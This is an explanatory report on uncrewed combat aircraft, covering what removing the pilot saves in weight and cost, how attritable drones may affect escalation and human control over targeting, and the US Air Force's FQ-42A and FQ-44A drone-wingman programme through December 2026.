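# Combat aircraft without crews: what removing the pilot does to cost, escalation and human control of weapons

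## What a crew demands of an aircraft, and how people control one without a crew

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a military aircraft that can fight, or help others fight, with nobody aboard. Most people call it a drone. A pilot may still fly it, from a ground station, a ship or another aircraft, or software may fly it along a route that people set beforehand. The US armed forces' definition takes in both cases: the aircraft carries no human operator and is "capable of flight with or without human remote control", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on drone categories. (The service is the research staff of the US Congress.)

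Engineers experimented with pilotless aircraft during the First World War, and the United States has flown reconnaissance drones since the 1960s. The modern armed drone dates from February 2001, when the US Air Force launched a Hellfire missile from a Predator, a slow propeller aircraft previously used only for surveillance. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022) reports that more than 95 countries had some sort of military drone in 2021, up from 60 in 2010.

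People make three claims about these aircraft: they are cheaper, so an air force can afford to lose them; losing them changes how crises escalate; and they remove human decisions from the use of force. All three depend on the absence of a crew, so it helps to know first what an aircraft needs in order to carry one.

### What is there only for the crew

The National Research Council's *Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (2000), an early study of how the US Air Force might use drones, described conventional aircraft as "dominated by the need to accommodate human operators". A human-accommodating constraint is a design requirement that exists only because a person is aboard. The main ones are listed below.

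| With a person aboard | What dropping it frees | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit and canopy | Volume near the nose, a cleaner shape | Sensors, radios and weapons, which can use that volume |
| Ejection seat | Weight | A wreck, if the aircraft goes down |
| Oxygen, cabin pressure and cooling | Weight and power | Cooling for the electronics |
| Displays and hand controls | Weight and space | Displays at a control station, and a data link to reach them |
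| A limit of roughly 9 g | Harder turns | A structure strong enough to survive them |
| Fatigue | Longer flights | Fuel, engine oil, and shifts of operators |
| Backup systems that protect a life | Weight and money | More accidents |
| The return flight | Range | The bill for a new aircraft |
| Rescue forces | Helicopters and their crews | Secrets in the wreckage |
| Regular training flights | Flying hours, fuel and wear | Operators who still need practice |

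Removing the hardware at the top of the table saves less weight than one might guess. In *Design of Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles and Their Integration into a Strike*, Kuhnert, Vos and colleagues used design software to draw up two jets, one with a pilot and one without, that could carry the same missiles to a target 1,390 km away and return. The uncrewed jet had no seat, furnishings, oxygen supply or engine firewall. It weighed 9,950 kg at takeoff, compared with 10,950 kg for the crewed jet. Only 360 kg of that difference is empty weight. Since both jets carry the same weapons, most of the rest must be the extra fuel that the heavier one burns. The cockpit also pushed the weapons bay backwards and made the crewed jet longer.

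Replacing a crewed aircraft with an equivalent uncrewed one therefore saves about a tenth. These figures come from a model calibrated on existing fighters and exclude any savings from a shorter service life or fewer backup systems, so the true gap could be wider. Both versions still need an engine, wings, sensors and weapons. An aircraft built to fly with or without a crew loses much of the saving. Hoehn and colleagues point out that the American B-21 bomber, which the Air Force intended to be optionally crewed, still needs the space and weight for people and their life support.

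The limit on acceleration is the constraint that enthusiasts mention most. One g is the ordinary pull of gravity. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can stand about nine times that for some seconds before the blood leaves the brain. A drone has no such limit, and Kuhnert and colleagues designed some of theirs for momentary turns of up to 14 g. They then sent them against a simulated modern air defence system. Most of the benefit of agility came between the clumsiest drones, which could hold a 3 g turn, and the next ones up. The most agile grew too large, and a larger aircraft shows up better on radar. (The team scaled the radar signatures crudely from that of an existing fighter and did not simulate air-to-air combat, where hard turns may count for more.)

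In the same exercise, the drone built to hold 7 g weighed 9,950 kg, and the one built for 3 g weighed 8,090 kg. Lowering the g requirement saved nearly twice as much weight as removing the pilot did. So if removing the pilot makes an aircraft much smaller and cheaper, it does so mainly because designers and generals will accept a worse aircraft when no life depends on it.

Returning to base also takes up half an aircraft's range. The jets in that study can fly 2,780 km, but their combat radius is 1,390 km. An aircraft that never returns can in principle reach twice as far on the same fuel, or do the same job with a smaller tank. Without a crew, an aircraft that does return can stay up far longer than a pilot could stay awake, because operators on the ground can change shifts until the engine's oil limits the flight.

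When a drone crashes in defended territory, nobody has to fly in helicopters to rescue a crew, but American crewed aircraft have had to bomb the wrecks of crashed drones to keep the technology from an enemy. Hoehn and colleagues note that drones also seem to have serious accidents more often than crewed aircraft, so an air force needs to buy more of them to keep the same number flying.

The last row of the table, training, may matter more to a budget than all the equipment. Fighter pilots have to fly often in peacetime to stay competent, and this wears out aircraft. In 2000 the National Research Council expected that drones might instead sit in storage for long periods and fly little except in combat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), US Air Force officials now hope that operators of drone wingmen, uncrewed jets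 meant to fly with crewed fighters, could train virtually while the aircraft fly less. The size of any savings is a question for the cost studies.

Unlike a crewed aircraft, a remotely piloted one needs a radio link to stay under control, directly to its pilot within about 50 miles (80 km) and by satellite beyond that. An enemy can jam the link, try to hijack it, or jam the GPS signals that most drones use to navigate. A pilot on board can fall back on a paper map. The National Research Council's conclusion in 2000 that communications would not limit military drones now looks wrong. Iraqi insurgents later tapped into unencrypted Predator video, and Hoehn and colleagues treat jamming and hacking as standing risks for all drones.

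A drone also needs many people. For four MQ-9 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, the US Air Force requires 49 people to run the missions and 59 near the front to launch, recover and maintain the aircraft. That is 27 people per aircraft, and more than half of the 108 do maintenance.

### From reusable to expendable

Armed forces sort drones by how willing they are to lose them. They mean to keep some for decades. Others are expendable, built to be used once or routinely lost. The clearest example is the one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target. Attritable aircraft (from "attrition") fall in between. They are built for reuse, but cheaply enough that a commander can accept losing some.

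*Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) describes how the US Air Force has tried to classify drones using flight counts and costs. An expendable drone flies once. An attritable one flies between 1 and 100 times and costs $2 million to $20 million. A "sophisticated" one flies many times, and its owners have very little tolerance for losing it. The House of Representatives once passed price caps for drone wingmen of $3 million for expendable, $10 million for attritable and $25 million for "exquisite" models. The Air Force objected, and the final law left the caps out. A year later, a House committee complained that the Pentagon's definition of attritable "remains ambiguous".

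According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an aircraft can be expendable in one campaign and indispensable in another, depending on the mission, the enemy, the allies and the public mood. On this view, "attritable" describes a commander's willingness to lose an aircraft, and price is only one of the things that affect it.

Making an aircraft recoverable can raise its cost. The Mitchell Institute (2025), an American air power think tank, gave players in a planning exercise a list of hypothetical wingmen. Two of them carried the same pair of air-to-air missiles and weighed about the same. The institute estimated that the expendable one, which could not land, would cost $2–6 million, and the recoverable one, which might come down by parachute, $2–15 million.

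### From remotely piloted to autonomous

A separate scale measures how much people leave to software. At one end, a person steers the aircraft over a data link for the whole mission; at the other, people launch the aircraft and it carries out the mission alone. Much of the confusion about drones comes from failing to separate who flies the aircraft from who chooses what it attacks. In Afghanistan, for example, the US Marine Corps used an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter that flew itself to remote outposts, but it carried cargo, so its autonomy did not involve the use of force.

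For weapons, the important question is who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) on autonomous weapons, even a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after launch, counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action.

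Officials and campaigners describe the same range by where the person stands:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. The Pentagon uses this phrase for semi-autonomous weapons.
- **On the loop:** the weapon can attack by itself, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself and nobody is in a position to intervene.

A person on the loop is useful only if they are aware of what is happening. The National Research Council warned in 2000 that operators of highly automated systems get bored, lose vigilance and have fewer cues to act on when something goes wrong. Operators also need enough time to intervene, and two seconds to press a stop button is too little.

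The two scales are independent, and aircraft exist with every combination of high and low. The US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray is a tanker drone that refuels fighters from an aircraft carrier. Pilots run its missions from consoles, and the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) gives an acquisition cost of $255.8 million per aircraft, including development. The small explosive drones that soldiers in Ukraine steer through video goggles depend just as much on a human operator, but they cost hundreds of dollars.

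Cheap and autonomous aircraft are older than many people think. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American forces sent small self-flying decoys to confuse Iraqi air defences. Hamilton writes in *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* that forces rarely recovered such vehicles. The decoys did not attack anything, but Israel's Harpy, a one-way drone, hunts for radars and attacks them, and some analysts think it already meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

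The combination of high cost and high autonomy is the rarest. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone that costs well over $100 million, flies its planned route largely by itself under an operator's supervision, but it is unarmed. Drone wingmen are near the middle in both cost and autonomy. Air Force officials have estimated their price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's, and the drones are meant to take direction from human pilots.

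### From the empty cockpit to the crisis

Escalation is the growth of a crisis or conflict, either in intensity (an air raid in answer to a shootdown, say) or in geographical extent. If removing the crew affects escalation and human control, it probably does so through a chain of causes:

1. With no crew, a loss costs less. Nobody dies or becomes a prisoner, and the aircraft may be cheaper to replace.
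2. Because a loss costs less, governments and commanders use more aircraft, in places where they would hesitate to send people.
3. More flights in dangerous places lead to more shootdowns, and the reaction to each differs from the reaction to a dead crew. Crises then escalate differently.
4. More aircraft, often under jamming, leave fewer human decisions per weapon, and software takes over some of them.

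This is a hypothesis, and any link in it could be wrong. The MQ-25 casts doubt on the first, since losing one would kill nobody but would still be very expensive. Some anecdotal evidence supports the second. In 2011 the US Air Force reportedly flew a stealthy RQ-170 drone through defended Pakistani airspace during the raid on Osama bin Laden, and Hoehn and colleagues suggest that it may have been sent partly to avoid casualties.

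The third link could go either way. Some analysts argue that states already treat the shooting down of a drone as less grave than the shooting down of a crew, which would make each incident safer. But the total risk is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that any one of them escalates. Suppose that a lost drone is half as likely to bring retaliation as a lost crew, and that governments, feeling safer, get into three times as many shootdowns. The expected number of retaliations then goes up by half. (These figures are invented. The real ones are what wargames and actual shootdowns might tell us.)

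The fourth link depends on the span of control, the number of aircraft one person can command competently at once. If that number is small, an air force that wants many drones must hire many operators or leave more decisions to software. It can still choose which decisions to leave to software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked towards having one pilot direct several aircraft, picking the targets and weapons while software handles the manoeuvring. The pilot could then give up nearly all of the flying and still decide whether to fire.

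## What removing the pilot saves: two cost studies

An aircraft without a seat, canopy or oxygen supply weighs about a tenth less than its crewed equivalent, a difference that would probably not make a general much more willing to lose one. If drones are much cheaper than this difference suggests, the savings must come from elsewhere. Two groups of American analysts have looked for them, one in fighter pilot training and the other in the cost of keeping surveillance aircraft in the air.

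### The price of a cockpit

Aircraft makers have an informal rule that production cost rises in proportion to empty weight. *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a Pentagon planning document for drones, uses this rule to estimate the cost of the pilot's equipment. The equipment weighs about 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg) in a single-seat aircraft and 5,000 pounds in a two-seater, or 10 to 15% of empty weight. At $1,500 per pound, in 1994 dollars, leaving it all out saves $4.5 million to $7.5 million per aircraft.

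Some estimates are higher. Bookstaber's *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a late-1990s essay in favour of combat drones, cites a trade magazine for the claim that the pilot accounts for up to 40% of a fighter's weight and volume. Including volume may explain some of the difference, since a cockpit is mostly air. The Pentagon's estimate lists the items it covers and is the better guide to cost, but it is still nearly four times the 360 kg of empty weight that Kuhnert and colleagues saved in their design exercise.

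The Pentagon also warned that much of the money saved is spent on the ground station, its communication links and the software that does much of the pilot's work. In 2002 flight-critical software cost $500 to $600 per line, and a fighter's flight control system could run to more than a million lines. Crewed jets also need much of that code, so only part of the cost is specific to drones. One station can control several aircraft, which offsets some of the expense.

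Drones have not been cheaper to develop, either. In year-2000 dollars, the Global Hawk cost $205 million to reach its first flight, and the crewed U-2 spy plane cost $243 million. The X-45, an experimental combat drone, cost $173 million, more than the F-16's $103 million. Mechanics spent only 1.5% of their F-16 maintenance hours in 2002 on the crew's equipment.

### A fleet that does not need to practise

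*The $100 Billion Question* (2015), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates what the US Navy would save by replacing its F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighters with an uncrewed aircraft instead of a crewed one. It assumes that the two hypothetical aircraft cost the same to develop and build and fight equally well, so it counts no savings from leaving out the cockpit. The whole difference in cost comes from how many aircraft the Navy must buy and how much it must fly them.

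The Navy has ten air wings, the groups of aircraft that fly from its carriers, and each would need 24 of the new fighters. The rest of the fleet follows from that number:

| Aircraft for | How CNAS derives the number | Crewed | Uncrewed, conservative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air wings | 24 in each of 10 wings | 240 | 240 |
| Training | 37% of the air-wing aircraft if crewed; 16 if not | 89 | 16 |
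| Depot maintenance | 15% of air-wing and training aircraft | 49 | 38 |
| Replacing losses | 3 per 100,000 flying hours, over 25 years | 85 | 70 |
| **Total** | | **463** | **364** |

Each air-wing aircraft flies 31 hours a month and each training aircraft 23, which comes to about 2.85 million hours for the crewed fleet over 25 years. At three losses per 100,000 hours, a rate CNAS took from the F/A-18's accident record, the Navy loses 85 aircraft and has to replace them.

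The conservative uncrewed case changes only the training squadron. Software flies the aircraft and lands it on the ship, while an operator decides where it goes and what it does. Operators don't need to maintain flying skills, so they can do much of their training in simulators. The Navy keeps 16 training aircraft because deck crews and mechanics need real ones to work on and squadrons must exercise with crewed aircraft. A smaller training fleet also means fewer aircraft in the depot and fewer crashes. The total of 364 comes from using 16 training aircraft instead of 89 in the published formulas.

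That is 99 fewer aircraft and about half a million fewer flying hours. At the middle of the three prices that CNAS considered ($175 million per aircraft and $39,000 per flying hour), the saving is about $37 billion, or about 19% of the $199 billion it would cost to buy and operate the crewed fleet. At the lowest price, that of the Navy's F-35C, the same calculation gives roughly $27 billion, close to the minimum saving of about $30 billion over 30 years that CNAS published.

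CNAS thought a saving of over $100 billion was more likely. That would require a bolder change by the Navy, which *To Save Money, Go Unmanned* (Scharre and Burg, 2014) had described the year before. Carriers take turns at sea, and only about six can go to war at short notice. The Navy still buys aircraft for ten wings because pilots at home have to keep flying. Drones could move from a returning ship to the next one to leave, so the Navy could buy six wings' worth. Scharre and Burg expected this to save 40 to 50% of the cost of buying and operating the fleet.

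The numbers hang together. With six wings, the same formulas give about 227 aircraft and a saving of $96 billion at the middle price, or 48%. (Burg had until 2013 managed strategic studies for Northrop Grumman's naval combat drone programme, and so had good reason to know the subject and perhaps some reason to like the answer.)

The Pentagon estimated in 2002 that training took up more than 95% of the flying time of its crewed aircraft, or 50% for surveillance aircraft. *UAS Roadmap 2005* reports that the United States had by then lost 301 F-16s, only six of them in combat. The combat drone the Pentagon was planning in 2002 had a design life of 4,000 hours, compared with 8,000 for a crewed strike aircraft. But it might spend 2,000 of those hours in combat operations, compared with about 400 for the crewed aircraft.

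The saving depends on automation as well as on removing the pilot from the aircraft. Scharre and Burg contrast the Global Hawk, which pilots direct with a keyboard and mouse, with the Predator and Reaper, which pilots fly by hand from the ground. Learning to control a Global Hawk takes 75% fewer flying hours than learning to fly the E-8, a large crewed surveillance jet. If pilots had to land a naval drone on a ship by joystick, they would need far more practice, and much of the $30 billion saving would disappear.

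The saving would also disappear if the drones crashed often. CNAS assumed the same loss rate for both aircraft. If the uncrewed one crashed about seven times per 100,000 flight hours, the Navy would have to buy as many drones as crewed jets. The Predator had 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2002, while the F-16 had 3.5 in a recent year. One reason for such gaps, according to the Pentagon, is that designers find it hard to defend backup systems and high-quality parts against cost cuts when there is no pilot to protect.

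Nobody has tested the calculation on a real fleet. Defense Daily's *A More Effective Alternative to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft* recounts that the Navy cancelled its carrier-based surveillance and strike drone in 2016 and later bought the MQ-25 tanker. CNAS called its own work a "think piece" with many simplifying assumptions. One of them, that simulators can replace training flights, looks doubtful for any drone that fights alongside people. Even if the drone's operators can learn in a simulator, the fighter pilots need it in the air to practise with, and the Pentagon expected this to reduce the savings.

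### Cheaper by the hour, but for fewer hours

CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which the Congressional Budget Office published in 2021, deals with aircraft that exist. Its analysts compared the Air Force's RQ-4 Global Hawk with the Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol jet. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a post on a defence procurement blog, gives the detailed figures. Subtracting recurring cost from life-cycle cost shows how much of each flying hour goes on buying the aircraft:

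| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) | RQ-4 relative to P-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million | 22% lower |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 | 60% higher |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 | 38% lower |
| Acquisition cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 | 33% higher |
| **Life-cycle cost per flying hour** | **$35,200** | **$42,300** | **17% lower** |

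The RQ-4 drone is cheaper than the crewed P-8 both to buy and to run, but its advantage shrinks by more than half when the two costs are combined, because CBO expects RQ-4s to have shorter lives. The figures imply that an RQ-4 flies about 14,500 hours over its life and a P-8 about 24,800. At their yearly flying rates, that is about 15 years of service for the RQ-4 and 42 for the P-8. If the RQ-4 lasted as many hours as the P-8, its acquisition cost would fall to about $9,700 per hour and its overall cost advantage would be 33%.

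Accidents can end a drone's service life early. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost 23 RQ-4s per million flying hours, while the Navy had yet to lose a P-8. At the RQ-4's rate, an aircraft has a slightly more than one-in-four chance of being destroyed before it reaches 14,500 flying hours. In CBO's comparison of three drones and six crewed surveillance aircraft, the drones flew about twice as many hours a year, on longer flights, and crashed considerably more often.

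Still, 23 losses per million hours is fewer than the 30 that CNAS assumed for a crewed carrier fighter. Whether drones seem accident-prone depends on which aircraft they are compared with. This comparison probably favors the RQ-4, which cruises at high altitude for a day at a time and so spends few of its hours taking off or landing.

The RQ-4 and the P-8 are also hard to compare. The P-8 can carry much more equipment, which explains some of its extra cost. It was also a young aircraft in 2021, and its operating costs may rise as it ages, which would favour the drone. Acquisition Talk suggests a better comparison between the crewed E-11A and the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, since both relay battlefield communications. The 17% is therefore a rough figure, and it is close to the 19% from the Navy calculation partly by luck.

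The Navy's hypothetical drones would save money by flying less than crewed fighters, while the Air Force's existing surveillance drones cost less per hour than crewed surveillance aircraft partly because they fly more. This difference makes sense if fighters fly mostly to train their pilots and surveillance drones are in constant demand.

*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that remotely crewed aircraft were cheaper per hour to fly, but commanders asked for so many more hours that overall costs did not fall. By 2015 the Air Force's RQ-4s were flying more than 32,000 hours a year, while the crewed U-2s they might have replaced still flew 16,000 to 17,000. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in 2017, roughly six times the total for all the Air Force's crewed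 surveillance aircraft.

### The people, networks and software behind the aircraft

CSIS found that the Air Force spent about as much on personnel for each Predator as for each F-16 fighter, and about as much for each Reaper as for each F-22. The drones look cheaper per flight hour because they fly so much, which spreads the wages over more hours.

The Air Force caused some of this itself by copying the staffing of its crewed squadrons and reserving nearly all drone piloting for officers. The Army, by contrast, let enlisted soldiers fly a similar aircraft with point-and-click controls. The Air Force did save on training. CSIS reports that, by some estimates, training a drone pilot costs 95% less than training a pilot for a crewed aircraft. Even so, a fifth of the Air Force's drone pilot posts were empty in 2019.

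Gilli and Gilli (2016) argue in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* that a drone like the Predator works only as part of a large system of communications, bases and other advanced equipment, which an air force needs experience to run. They conclude that the cost and complexity of this system will keep many countries from using drones in military operations, and that drones are therefore unlikely to redistribute power between states.

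How much this matters depends on the buyer. The United States already owned satellites and overseas bases when it bought its drones, so each new drone added little to those costs. A country with neither would have to pay for both. The argument is much weaker for small drones whose operators stand within radio range, and the war in Ukraine has since shown how much an army can do with them.

Drone wingmen rely on software for more of their flying, and their costs are mostly guesswork. In *CCA Sticker Shock*, Sharp (2025) modelled what the US Air Force's programme might cost up to 2045. The total was $35 billion to $55 billion if each wingman cost $9 million, and $80 billion to $125 billion if each cost $37 million. A fourfold increase in the aircraft's price therefore only slightly more than doubled the total. Buying about 1,000 of the cheaper aircraft, the number the Air Force proposed in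 2023, would cost about $9 billion, or at most about a quarter of the total. The rest would go on development, people, supplies and maintenance.

These estimates deserve some caution because they draw on a confidential survey of 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks (Sharp, 2025, *Ready Player None*), and no air force has operated such a fleet long enough to check them. Sharp considers the programme affordable, at less than 5% of Air Force spending over ten years, but objects that officials quote the price of the airframe as if it were the cost of the capability.

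### Where the rest of the cheapness comes from

US Air Force officials set out to build drone wingmen for a third of a fighter's price, a cut of 67%. One of them said in March 2026 that the programme was doing "much better than that", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. By the Pentagon's estimate, leaving out the pilot's equipment can account for 10 to 15 percentage points of that cut, and for less once the cost of the ground station is included. Removing the pilot therefore accounts for about a fifth of the saving at most. The rest comes from building a smaller aircraft to a lower standard.

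Prices per pound support the same conclusion. At a 2024 conference, Robert Winkler of the drone maker Kratos put crewed fighters and surveillance aircraft at $4,000 to $6,000 per pound and wingman-type drones at about $1,200, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Drones Could Cost Less Than $1,200 per Pound*. Removing an ejection seat makes an aircraft lighter, but it doesn't make each remaining pound 70 to 80% cheaper. To achieve that reduction, a manufacturer has to use simpler parts and equipment or design the aircraft for a shorter life.

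Winkler has a commercial interest in selling drones, and there is little evidence for such prices. Participants in a Mitchell Institute workshop on what sort of drones to build generally preferred larger numbers of less capable ones. But they assumed a price of about $1,000 per pound, which the institute's own analysts called "optimistic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Leaders*.

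Removing the pilot also contributes to the lower standard, because designers can accept a worse aircraft when no life depends on it. The builders of the RQ-4, which cost $239 million each, evidently chose not to.

A lower standard saves money only if the aircraft can still do the job. The opinion article in Defense Daily argues that the American wingmen cannot contribute meaningfully to a war with China, and that the United States should develop a more capable drone with a useful range. If that is right, the wingmen are poor value even at a third of the price. CNAS avoided this problem by assuming equal capability, but that assumption also means its savings cannot simply be added to those from building a smaller aircraft. A cheap drone that hardly flies in peacetime has less training cost to avoid.

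Going further and making an aircraft cheap enough to throw away often costs more in the long run. RAND, an American research institute, compared reusable and expendable versions of small drones and found the reusable ones substantially cheaper if a conflict requires more than a few sorties. Expendable drones made sense only if the Pentagon could be certain of using them just a few times, if losses would stay high for a long time, or if recovering the aircraft would be very expensive.

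Sensors can also undo the saving. Winkler expected mission equipment to be the main cost of a wingman, and said that industry had no good mid-priced sensor. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* gives a price of about $30 million for a Reaper and up to $50 million for one with advanced sensors. The manufacturer confirmed a lower price, about $16 million, to Task & Purpose, a military news site, which valued recent combat losses at between $300 million and just under $600 million. After losing Reapers over Iran in 2026, the Air Force had fewer than its own minimum. No crews died, but the losses left Pentagon officials worried about the aircraft's cost and its ability to survive even moderately capable air defences.

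## The US Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force wants combat aircraft that it can send into defended airspace more readily than a Reaper or a fighter with a pilot inside. In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production: the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril, a much younger arms company. Both are small jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from people. (The prototypes have a Y in front of their names, as in YFQ-44A.)

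### Two small jets

Blue Force Technologies, a small firm that Anduril bought in 2023, designed the Fury as a training opponent for fighter pilots. The firm described a jet about 20 feet (6 m) long, with a 17-foot wingspan, a business-jet engine and a maximum weight of about 5,000 pounds (2,300 kg), though the production aircraft may be larger. An F-16 is more than twice as long and can weigh about eight times as much at takeoff. General Atomics developed the Vengeance from its experimental XQ-67A drone, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*.

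Leaving out the pilot saves a larger share of weight in an aircraft this small than in a full-sized fighter. The Pentagon's 2002 estimate of 3,000 pounds for one pilot's equipment is at most 15% of a fighter's empty weight, but 60% of the Fury's weight with full tanks and weapons. Even the 360 kg that Kuhnert and colleagues saved in their design exercise would be about a sixth of the Fury's loaded weight. The tiny crewed jets that exist don't carry medium-range missiles for hundreds of miles. Leaving out the cockpit explains only a small part of the price cut, but a fighter this small probably could not exist with one.

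Leaving out the cockpit also freed the top of the nose for other uses. General Atomics put the engine's air intake on the aircraft's back and a weapons bay in its belly. Anduril put the intake under the nose and hangs the missiles beneath the wings. Missiles inside a bay cause no drag and are harder to see on radar, but the bay takes up room that could hold fuel. Both aircraft have fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile about 12 feet long.

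The first wingmen will have a combat radius of more than 700 miles, greater than that of the F-22 or F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*. They cannot refuel in the air in their current form. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida at the start of December 2026. If they made no stops, that distance is consistent with the official combat radius, which allows for the trip out, the trip back and some fuel for fighting.

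Both aircraft need a runway. Anduril says the Fury can use a short one, though its statement gave no length. The need for runways matters in the Pacific, where Chinese missiles threaten the nearest American bases. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted language suggesting that later wingmen may need the range to fly to a war from the continental United States. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, replied that the aircraft could "hop" through bases on the way, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*. They could cross the ocean that way, but the last base would still have to be within several hundred miles of the fighting.

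### A price near a Reaper's

The Air Force keeps the drones' exact price secret. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter purchases, said in June that the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or somewhere under $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Breaking Defense puts the average price of an F-35A in the current batch at about $83 million, so a third is about $28 million.

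At $28 million, a wingman would cost more than a basic Reaper but less than one with the best sensors. It would also have exceeded the $25 million cap that the House once passed for "exquisite" wingmen. The Air Force separately licenses the software that flies the missions. Helfrich was comparing aircraft, and it is unclear whether his figure of one-third includes the licence.

The next batch may be cheaper. The Air Force first imagined it as a stealthy, high-end aircraft, but reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simple drones would be more valuable in a Pacific war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, would like it to cost "maybe half" as much as the first. Tirpak reports in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* that industry officials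 expect an aircraft at that price to be closer to a reusable cruise missile.

### Attritable in all but name

In 2023 Major General Scott Jobe, a senior Air Force planner, called it "a common misconception" that the wingmen would be attritable, because the Air Force intended to reuse them. He also said that commanders in the field would decide whether a task justified sending a wingman on a one-way mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*. Attritable aircraft are reusable by definition, and a wingman that a commander may send on a one-way mission is attritable. The Air Force's briefing slides on the programme use the phrase "risk-tolerant platforms".

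Jobe may have wanted to stop people expecting something cheap. When the Air Force earlier tried to classify its drones, attritable ones cost $2 million to $20 million, and the wingmen may well cost more. The first fleet will also be small, at 150 aircraft. A commander who loses ten in a week will have lost 7% of the fleet, and generals may be more protective of them than the slides suggest.

The Air Force's peacetime plans do assume a short life for the aircraft. Wilsbach expects most of them to sit in hangars in "flyable storage" and fly about once a month, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. If each flight lasts two or three hours, a wingman would fly less than a tenth of the 31 hours a month that a fighter flew in the CNAS study. It would make about 120 flights in ten years. General David Allvin, Wilsbach's predecessor, said that the first wingmen would be less relevant by then and that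 "we aren't building a sustainment structure" for them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin Says CCA Will Be ‘Pathfinder’ for New Way of Acquisition*.

Keeping the drones in storage saves money on training, but pilots will have few chances to practise with the real aircraft. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who started the programme, expects simulations and exercises to build their trust in the drones instead, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026).

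### From contract to missile shot

The programme has moved quickly for a fighter, taking 26 months from the prototype contracts to the production orders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Air Force picks General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes |
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A makes its first flight |
| October 2025 | The YFQ-44A makes its first flight |
| February 2026 | Mission software from outside companies begins flying on both types |
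| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes shortly after takeoff |
| 17 June 2026 | The Air Force orders both into production |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot commands a YFQ-44A in flight |
| November 2026 | A YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 from its internal bay |
| December 2026 | Two of each type fly to Florida for the Emerald Flag exercise |

The June orders should give the Air Force more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force has since set a goal of at least 500 by 2032.

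Software caused the main setbacks at both companies. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* reports that Anduril wanted its aircraft to fly semi-autonomously from the start, which delayed the first flight by months. The General Atomics crash happened because the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software and resumed flying about six weeks later, and Helfrich said the crash played no part in the choice of suppliers. The pause would probably have been longer, and the company would probably have faced harder questions, if the crash had killed a test pilot.

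Both missiles were fired at a "digital target", which existed only as data, in empty airspace over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force announced the second shot at the end of November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). A year earlier, Australia's Boeing-built wingman had hit a real target drone.

Emerald Flag is the first large exercise for the American pair. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the wingmen for service, said in September that it would be the first live demonstration of a complete attack sequence alongside older and newer fighters. By 3 December the aircraft had only just arrived. The Air Force has published no results and has promised only "limited details" after the exercise.

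### Who commands, and what the software does

A wingman runs on two layers of software. The manufacturer supplies the flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and was at fault in the April crash. The second layer, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, turns orders into tactics. The Air Force buys this layer separately and requires every supplier to use a common, government-owned interface, so that one company's program can run on another company's aircraft. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

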